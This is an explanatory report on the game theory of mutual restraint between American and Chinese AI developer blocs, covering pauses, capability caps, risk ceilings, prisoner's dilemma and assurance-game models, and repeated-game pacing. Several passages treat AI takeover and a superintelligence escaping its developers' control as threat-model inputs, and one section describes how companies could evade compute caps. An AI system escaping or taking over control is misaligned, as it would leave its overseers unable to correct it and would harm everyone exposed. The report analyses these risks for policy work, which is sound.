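# Mutual restraint between blocs of AI developers: free-riding and stability

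## What are AI blocs, and what would restraint between them involve?

An AI bloc is a group of AI developers that share a government, an alliance or an agreement, and that compete with another such group. In late 2026 the two most important blocs are the American companies and the Chinese companies. Restraint means developing AI capabilities more slowly than a bloc could, up to a full pause, while racing means developing them at full speed. Both blocs might be safer if both slowed down, but each has reasons to let the other slow down without doing so itself.

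### The blocs in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main competitors at the frontier of American AI, though xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this with China, where dozens of firms produce competitive models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have model families, and even Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026. According to Gul, these firms compete as hard with each other as with foreign rivals. A promise of restraint from China or the United States would therefore have to hold for companies that are competing with others in their own country.

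A third bloc exists only as a proposal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls bridge powers, pool chips, researchers and data to build a frontier model together. It estimates that the US has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Counted in H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, the capacity of the G7 countries other than the US was 79,000 in October 2025, about a third of China's 231,000 and a fourteenth of America's 1,079,000. Their bloc would be smaller (fewer members, or a smaller share of the stakes) and probably trailing (behind in capability), though a bloc can be one without the other.

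Companies could also form a bloc by private agreement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) mentions the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them.

The two main blocs, American and Chinese developers, appear to be several months apart. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks for two leading Chinese models,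 down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Then in July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's previous flagship in a widely watched ranking of text answers. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the mood but went too far, since UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model well below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A difference in scores does not convert neatly into months, and a few points near the top of a test can take a long time to gain. A gap of between four and eight months seems a fair estimate.

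In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that what matters for restraint is how the gap between American and Chinese AI would change if the Americans slowed down, so today's gap may be the wrong measure. China develops some of its AI capability itself and gets the rest from the US through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes the related point that slower American labs would leave Chinese labs with less to copy or steal. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the group's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped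 advancing.

In November 2026, the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people who said that Z.ai's next flagship model was late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. They also said that Moonshot expected the six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. This evidence is limited, because the sources are anonymous and Z.ai released a smaller model that same week, but it fits the idea that a trailing bloc's speed depends partly on the leader's.

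### What restraint could consist of

The AI Futures Project set out four common forms of restraint for US regulators a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing the frontier. The Project takes this to mean moderating when developers build AIs above a given level of capability. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce such rules, and subtler rules require more demanding observation.

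| Form of restraint | Example rule | What an outsider must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Cap on capability research | At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% | How the company classifies each use of its chips, and whether the safety work appears in public |
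| Delay on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model the researchers use, and which activities count as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A pause is the easiest form of restraint to check, since any training breaks it. It would still allow a little progress, because companies could generate training data in advance and store it, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

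A cap is hard to enforce because regulators must tell one use of chips from another. A developer could let an outside firm run its model to produce training data, record this as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban purchases of AI-generated data. It also expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two. It would therefore require companies to publish nearly everything they do with the computing power set aside for safety.

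The delay on research models has large effects if AI systems dramatically speed up AI research and small effects if they don't, so sceptics of rapid self-improvement give up little by accepting it.

A risk ceiling comes closest to the actual aim, but risk can't be measured directly. Assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the danger, and a regulator would average their estimates. Companies would have strong reason to pressure the assessors. A ceiling of 1 percent a month also allows substantial risk. Under the formula Gan uses, it amounts to an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in a year for one company, and about 30 percent for three companies all at the limit. In the AI Futures Project's own worked example, the ceiling lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent.

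Gan also separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of using an existing one. A pause removes the danger of new training while it lasts, but the danger from models already in use keeps accumulating. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what safety researchers do with the time.

Restraint could also be conditional. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that policymakers set risk thresholds for automated AI research. If a developer crossed one, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards spreading existing capabilities or towards safety.

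Requiring companies to give auditors the same access as employees is a lot to ask, even within a single bloc. An agreement between blocs would ask much more, because some of the auditors would answer to the rival bloc.

### Two temptations

The motives that work against restraint come in two kinds, and people often run them together.

One obstacle to restraint is the prize, the commercial or strategic advantage that goes to whoever leads. Suppose two developers agree to hold back their next models for six months, and a contract worth 10 will go to whichever sells first. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning the contract, which is worth 5 on average. If only one sells early, it collects the full 10 and the other gets nothing.

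The other is free-riding, which means enjoying the lower risk that others pay for while contributing less. Suppose three developers share a danger, and each can run a testing programme that costs it 3 and spares each of the three an expected loss of 2. Each programme is worth 6 in total, but the developer that pays for it gets back only 2 of its 3, so nobody starts. If all three did start, each would come out 3 ahead (benefits of 6, minus its cost of 3). But each would do better still by dropping out, because it would get 4 from the others' programmes and pay nothing.

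Nobody in the testing example is trying to win anything. The three developers who share a danger will underpay for safety even if no prize exists, whereas the two who agreed to wait would have no reason to break their word without the contract. People probably confuse the two motives because a real delay usually involves both. A developer that waits lowers a danger for everyone and also gives up its chance at the contract. Askell and colleagues also use "free-riding" for a third situation, in which a late entrant profits from the front-runner's research.

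The rule about publishing safety work discourages companies from counting capability research toward their safety share. A company that did this would pay for all of the research, and its competitors could use the results for free.

### Three games from one table

Game theory can describe such situations with a few terms. A player is anyone who makes a choice, here each bloc. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices that are all best replies to each other, so no player gains by changing only its own choice.

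In the table below, the first number in each cell is bloc A's payoff and the second is bloc B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If bloc B holds back, bloc A gets a payoff of 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and B faces the same payoffs. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by holding back. Askell and colleagues describe the AI version as a race to the bottom on safety, in which the companies finish in much the same order as if all had held back, but with riskier systems.

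The game changes if racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried system endangers its own maker. A now prefers restraint if B restrains itself (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both blocs prefer mutual restraint. This is the assurance game, or stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither bloc wants to cheat, but each fears that the other will race, and that fear leads it to race too.

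For chicken, go back to the original table and change a different number: let mutual racing pay −1 instead of 1, so that it is worse than falling behind. If B races, A does best to yield and take 0. If B yields, A does best to race and take 4. In each of the two equilibria one bloc races and the other gives way, and they disagree about who should do which. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. (The assurance game and chicken each have a further equilibrium in which the players choose at random.)

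Trust has opposite effects in these last two games. Let *p* be the chance that the other bloc restrains itself. A bloc should hold back if restraint has a higher expected payoff than racing, which is the test Askell and colleagues apply.

- In the prisoner's dilemma this requires 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is never true.
- In the assurance game it requires 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above one half.
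- In chicken it requires 3*p* > 4*p* − (1 − *p*), so *p* must be *below* one half.

More trust therefore makes restraint more attractive in the assurance game and less attractive in chicken, where a bloc that expects the other to hold back will race. Askell and colleagues count trust among five things that favour cooperation, though they note the exception for chicken. The other four correspond to the four payoffs: a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from restraining oneself alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a worse result when everyone races. They expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, because a bloc gains more from racing alone when the lead is contested.

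Which game the United States and China are in depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race could end with a rival in front, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. Loss of control would hurt the winner too, which lowers the payoffs from racing alone and from racing together. If both payoffs in the table are changed accordingly, restraint becomes each side's best reply to anything the other does. The dilemma then disappears, and the remaining task is to persuade both governments that these payoffs are the real ones. For someone who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

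The US and Chinese blocs may not see the same payoffs. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while talk of a race has become common in Washington.

This simplifies a good deal. Restraint comes in degrees, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement, and each row and column represents a bloc as a single player, even though the bloc contains several rivals.

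### What "stable" means

Restraint is stable if no party gains by departing from it alone, given how the others would respond. In the table nobody responds, because the blocs choose once and at the same time. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by one party while the other keeps to the agreement. In practice, the other party can respond if it discovers the breakout within the response window, the time before the advance becomes decisive. If the response is fast and severe enough, the payoff from racing alone may drop below 4. If it drops below 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

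In larger groups, a coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In the earlier example, three developers who all pay for testing do not form a stable coalition, because any one of them would gain 1 by leaving while the other two kept paying.

A stable outcome need not be a good one. Mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma is stable, but it leaves both blocs with a third of what they could have had. Stable restraint can also be a poor outcome if both sides settle on a risk ceiling that is far too high and neither wants to change it. The table also shows only the blocs' own payoffs, and cooperation between them can affect others. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which customers benefit because firms fail to cooperate. A pact between two AI blocs could be as durable as a price-fixing cartel, and countries outside it might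 gain some safety while paying more for access to the best models.

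## Would either bloc gain by breaking a mutual pause?

If both blocs have paused and one starts racing again, it would get a larger share of the prize but also raise the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both sides. It gains by breaking the pause only if the first effect outweighs the second. The simplest way to compare them is again to treat each bloc as one player that chooses once. The calculations that follow are illustrative.

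### How dangerous racing has to be

Suppose the prize is worth 1. If both blocs restrain themselves or both race, each gets half on average. If only one races, it gets a larger share, *s*, and the other gets the rest. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Its probability is *p*₀ if neither bloc races, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do.

A bloc that keeps a mutual pause expects (1 − *p*₀)/2, which is half the prize multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. A bloc that breaks the pause expects (1 − *p*₁)*s*. Restraint is therefore a best reply to restraint if

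(1 − *p*₀)/2 ≥ (1 − *p*₁)*s*

If the pause itself carries no risk, so that *p*₀ = 0, this becomes *p*₁ ≥ 1 − 1/(2*s*).

| Share of the prize for a lone racer | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 17% |

If the winner takes everything, a bloc does better by holding back only when racing alone carries at least a 50 percent risk. If a lone racer gains only a little, a risk of about 17 percent is enough. These thresholds rise if the pause is risky too, for example because companies keep using dangerous models they already have. With a 5 percent risk during the pause, the 17 percent threshold rises to 21 percent.

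The thresholds are this high partly because the model assigns a catastrophe the same value as getting none of the prize, though most people would rather lose a race than die. If a catastrophe is worth −4 instead of 0, a loss four times the size of the prize, the threshold for a winner-takes-all race falls from 50 percent to 10 percent.

### A pause that could go either way

In this example, a bloc that races alone gets a share of 0.6. The risk of catastrophe is zero if both blocs pause, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. As before, a catastrophe is worth 0 and the first number in each cell is bloc A's payoff.

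| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.48 |
| **A races** | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.35, 0.35 |

If B pauses, A gets 0.50 by pausing too and 0.48 by racing. If B races, A gets 0.35 by racing too and 0.32 by pausing. This is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both pause and another in which both race. A should pause only if it is more than 60 percent confident that B will. The threshold is above one half because A loses 0.03 if it pauses when B races, but only 0.02 if it races when B pauses.

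The margin in favour of the pause is thin. A pause delays the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and if each bloc lost more than 4 percent of its share to the delay, both would do better by breaking the agreement.

Other small changes produce a different game. If the risk when both blocs race were 40 percent instead of 30, racing against a bloc that races would be worth 0.30, less than the 0.32 for yielding, and each bloc would hold back whatever the other did. If instead the risk were 10 percent when one bloc races and still 30 percent when both do, the game would be chicken. Breaking the pause would be worth 0.54, against 0.50 for keeping it, but yielding to a bloc that races would be worth 0.36, against 0.35 for racing too. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe to within ten percentage points, so I'd be wary of any confident claim about which game the blocs are in.

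### Why published models disagree

Trust alone can sustain a pause if the race is an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the question in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

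Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than *c* and an assurance game if it is less. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *c* is 1 and an assurance game when *c* is 3. Despite the report's title, its model doesn't determine which game the countries are in, because it doesn't estimate *c*.

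Both versions assume that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is racing faces *c* anyway and does best to race too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. They also consider chicken unrealistic in their model, but that judgement depends on the same assumption about *c*, whereas the chicken example above arises because two racers are much more dangerous than one.

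Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, Katzke and Futerman argue, a race endangers the leader. A rival facing permanent subordination might attack the leader's data centres. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could use it to take power at home. They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and being left behind 0.

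This conclusion depends on states wanting security rather than the prize. A state that only wants to survive gets everything it wants from a mutual pause, so even a slight danger in racing is enough reason to keep the pause. If the state also wants to win, the pause gives it only half of what it wants, and the thresholds in the first table apply again.

Katzke and Futerman add that verification needn't be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than racing. With their payoffs, a state needs to be only 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back. But those payoffs are extreme, because if survival is worth 10 and nothing else matters, a payoff of 2 for racing alone implies an 80 percent chance of ruin. If the chance of ruin is instead 10 percent and two racers are equally likely to win, the required confidence rises to 82 percent.

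In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and that if it doesn't build one, China has a 20 percent chance of doing so. The United States considers defeat as bad as extinction, so it builds. Inspections would have to cut the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent to change that decision. A pause can therefore be an equilibrium at moderate levels of danger, but it needs much better verification than Katzke and Futerman's table implies.

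Treating defeat as equal to extinction is questionable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same simplification in its model but acknowledges that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Correcting for this could make racing more tempting when the risk of extinction is low, because losing the race would be less bad than the model assumes.

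In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, then revise its payoffs step by step.

| Argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
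| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They point out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the dangers of each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use if its developer would lose too much by stopping. They argue that a narrow lead may not bring domination, because rivals can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Cooperating states could also share safety research and lower the risk of war.

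The argument about danger takes up much of the paper, but it leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact in these tables because racing alone still has a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Reducing the prize makes the two payoffs equal, and adding the benefits of cooperation makes restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached this result sooner, since a lone racer also runs many of the risks they describe and its payoff should fall too. They ask readers to take only the order of the numbers seriously. They also take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that situation unrealistic.

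The most detailed of these models comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. (Dung is a co-author, and two others belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.) Two states each choose to pause or to race, and four quantities determine the result:

- the capability gap between them;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all);
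- the cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which is low when the more capable state is almost sure to win.

A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, but its chances are lower if the other state races. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

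| *W* | *σ* | Keep a mutual pause if *C* is at least | Pause even against a racer if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.6 means that catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the value of winning. Below that level both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The middle range is wide for much the same reason that racing always answers racing in the RAND model: a second racer adds little danger, raising the chance of catastrophe only from 12 to 15 percent. (If one state is well ahead, there can also be an outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.)

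Anyone who thinks human extinction is several times worse than losing to a rival will put *C* above 1.6. The 15 percent risk is easier to dispute. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Those answers concern the arrival of superintelligence in general, but the figure in the model should be only the extra risk from racing. If racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5 percent risk, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

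*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reduces the question to one formula. A mutual pause has a value of 0, winning has a value of *W*, and doom has a value of −*D*. If *q* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, the expected value of racing alone is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Racing alone is worse than pausing if *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

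The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who wrote that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure is about right for someone who thinks doom is only as bad as winning is good, and it also appears in the top row of the first table, where a catastrophe is no worse than defeat.

How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a bloc that breaks a mutual pause has no rival in the race. It does affect how much trust the pause requires. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a bloc must be at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*) confident that the other will hold back. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence is 100 percent when the risk of doom is 10 percent, and 44 percent when the risk is 20 percent. A pause at the threshold is therefore an equilibrium, but any doubt about the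 other bloc would give each a reason to break it.

So an argument the essay tries to rebut still has some force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be unstable because of the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others would act on it. The incentive is characteristic of a prisoner's dilemma, but the fear can also make cooperation fail in an assurance game.

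*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. The players decide when to deploy AGI, and the same risk appears in all their payoffs, so it cancels out. This makes sense if someone is certain to deploy and only the order is undecided. But if a mutual pause would otherwise hold, the bloc that breaks it creates a risk that wasn't there, and the risk no longer cancels out.

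### If one bloc doubts the danger

These calculations all assume that both blocs see the same risks. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues each leave differing beliefs to future work, but such differences are probably the most serious objection to the case for a stable pause, because leaders plainly disagree. In September 2026, two days after Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Trump and allies dismiss the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

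The LessWrong essay relies on the views of company heads, noting that Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have put the risk at 10 percent or more. But governments would have to make any pact between the American and Chinese blocs. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a popular version of the Roussel paper published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the gains from racing outweigh the drawbacks.

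Return to the example in which a lone racer gets 0.6 of the prize. Bloc A still believes that one racer creates a 20 percent risk and two create 30. Bloc B believes the figures are 5 and 10 percent. By its own estimates, B's payoffs are:

| | A restrains itself | A races |
|---|---|---|
| **B restrains itself** | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| **B races** | 0.57 | 0.45 |

One sceptical bloc is enough to start a race. B, which doubts the danger, races whatever A does. A takes the danger seriously, but it can foresee that B will race, and it gets 0.35 by racing and 0.32 by yielding, so it races too.

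B would still prefer a mutual pause, worth 0.50 to it, to the race it ends up in, worth 0.45. B is in a prisoner's dilemma, while A is in an assurance game. B therefore has a reason to sign an agreement with penalties, even though it would break a promise without them. A penalty slightly above 0.07, or 7 percent of the prize, would keep it in the pause.

If A put the risk from a two-sided race higher, at 40 percent, it would yield and let B race alone. B would then get 0.57, its best possible result. A government that expects its rival to yield has a reason to sound sceptical about the risk even if it is privately worried, so public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe.

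A may also be unsure whether B is a sceptic. A will keep the pause only if it is more than 60 percent confident that B will hold back, so it must think the chance that B is a sceptic is below 40 percent. B has to be equally confident about A. Two blocs that both fear a race could therefore end up in one because neither is sure that the other fears one too.

Better evidence of danger might bring beliefs closer together, but perhaps not soon. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, traces part of the dispute to different standards of evidence. Some sceptics hold that nobody can validly assign a probability to AI doom without earlier cases and a known mechanism. They may not accept any estimate of *p*₁ until after a disaster.

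The other option is to make breaking the pause less rewarding. A bloc that estimates the risk of racing alone at 5 percent will keep a mutual pause if a lone racer can expect no more than 53 percent of the prize. Guaranteed access to each other's best models would lower that share towards 53 percent, as would a credible threat to resume racing as soon as a breach was discovered.

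## Can the threat of a renewed race keep both blocs restrained?

A bloc that breaks a pause gets a head start, but it also gives its rival a reason to race again. The calculations so far left out the rival's response because each bloc chose only once. If the blocs choose repeatedly, each can make its restraint depend on the other's, and a pause can hold even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How retaliation works

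In the original prisoner's dilemma, a bloc gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose the blocs play this game every six months with no known end, and each follows a grim trigger. Under this rule, a bloc holds back as long as the other always has, and races forever after any breach. A bloc that breaks the pause then gains 1 in the first period and loses 2 in every later one.

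Let *δ* be the weight a bloc gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Keeping the pause is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) and breaking it is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the pause holds if *δ* is at least one third. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, applies the same formula to payoffs of 30, 37 and 17 and gets a threshold of 0.35. In that study *δ* is the chance that the game continues for another round.

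That chance matters for AI because a head start might settle the contest. Suppose one period of racing alone has a probability *q* of giving the bloc that breaks the pause a permanent lead, worth 4 in every later period. The pause then holds only if *δ*(1 − *q*) is at least one third. With a *δ* of 0.9, it holds as long as *q* is below 63 percent. Above that, the bloc is too likely to win before punishment starts for the threat to deter it.

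The folk theorem in game theory, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises it, is that players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough and detect and punish breaches well enough. The theorem doesn't show that they will cooperate, since permanent racing is also an equilibrium.

The punisher must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the prisoner's dilemma it is, because racing is the best reply to racing. But in chicken, a bloc that discovers a breach does better to yield than to start the race it threatened, so the threat won't deter a rival that foresees this. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it doesn't rely on any threat or promise that a player would abandon when the time came.

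### A race with a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, apply this standard to a two-firm model of a race that either side can slow down at any time.

- At every moment each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, and each firm sees the other's capability.
- A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
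- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and the risk grows, or at least doesn't fall, with the distance above safety.
- A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Pacing means moving along the safety threshold at speed *g*, which carries no risk. When firms race from the threshold, the risk rises as the frontier moves further from it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore summarise this rising risk as an effective hazard, the constant risk per unit of time that would give two racing firms the same expected profits.

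One of the paper's two cutoffs for the effective hazard is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is how much faster each firm's profit grows if both race instead of pacing. When the effective hazard is below this cutoff, the extra growth is worth the danger, and both firms prefer a race to joint pacing.

The higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the safe speed, it gives up all the growth from its own faster progress, while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing is therefore worthwhile only if the danger is greater.

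| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing only | Above 1.0 |

The last column uses Fudenberg and Koh's example, in which *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3. They set the risk so that the effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region.

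The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, a firm's own racing raises its profit by about 20 percent a year, its rival's racing lowers that profit by 10 percent, and the firm discounts the future at 30 percent. The effective hazard is then 9 percent a year, and the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent.

### Why the leader won't slow down alone

In the example, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower starts with 0.10, which is a one-year lead on the ten-year scale. Payoffs are expected future profits, measured relative to the leader's current profit.

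If both firms race, the leader keeps its lead and gets a payoff of 0.3448. If it slows to the safe speed while the follower keeps racing, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years. Those two years are free of danger, but if the race then resumes, the leader has given up its lead and its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

| What the leader does | What happens after the follower catches up | Leader's payoff |
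|---|---|---|
| Races at once | The follower never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Slows down | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Slows down | Both pace | 0.3699 |

The last row follows from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. If two firms start tied at the threshold, each gets 0.4 from joint pacing and 0.3448 from racing. Both would be better off pacing, but the leader can't achieve this by slowing down alone.

The leader doesn't need much trust, though. With these payoffs, it should slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the follower will pace after catching up, compared with 60 percent in the previous section's assurance game. The threshold is lower because the leader can watch what the follower does at the tie and race again if necessary, so it risks only its lead.

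This explains some of what AI executives say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a pause would be worth advocating if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the example, pacing is an equilibrium and needs no outside enforcement, as long as the leader has some reason to expect it.

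In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up while the leader waits, and then both pace. The follower's progress adds no danger because risk depends only on the frontier. If the follower moved more slowly, the leader would also have to wait longer and would be less willing to do so.

Between the American and Chinese blocs, this would mean that American companies stayed at the safe speed until Chinese companies caught up. It would be much harder to persuade U.S. policymakers to accept this than to accept a simultaneous slowdown by both blocs.

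The leader's willingness to wait also depends on the size of its lead. In the example, a leader more than 0.29 ahead (about three years) would rather race than wait, even if the follower were certain to pace afterwards. The gap between the American and Chinese blocs is four to eight months, well below that limit.

Firms that are level with each other pause until safety catches up if the frontier starts only a little above the safety threshold, but they keep racing if it starts far above, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would itself be dangerous. A pause that would have held early on might therefore fail if it began a few years later.

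### What a threat of permanent racing adds

Fudenberg and Koh also let the firms use a grim trigger, so that any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. They prove that this threat sustains permanent pacing from a tie exactly when both firms prefer pacing to racing at every later date. With the example's profits, this requires the effective hazard to be at or above the lower cutoff, which is the same condition as before. The trigger doesn't widen the range in which pacing is possible because, under the ordinary pacing strategy, a firm that breaks away already faces a rival that races after it.

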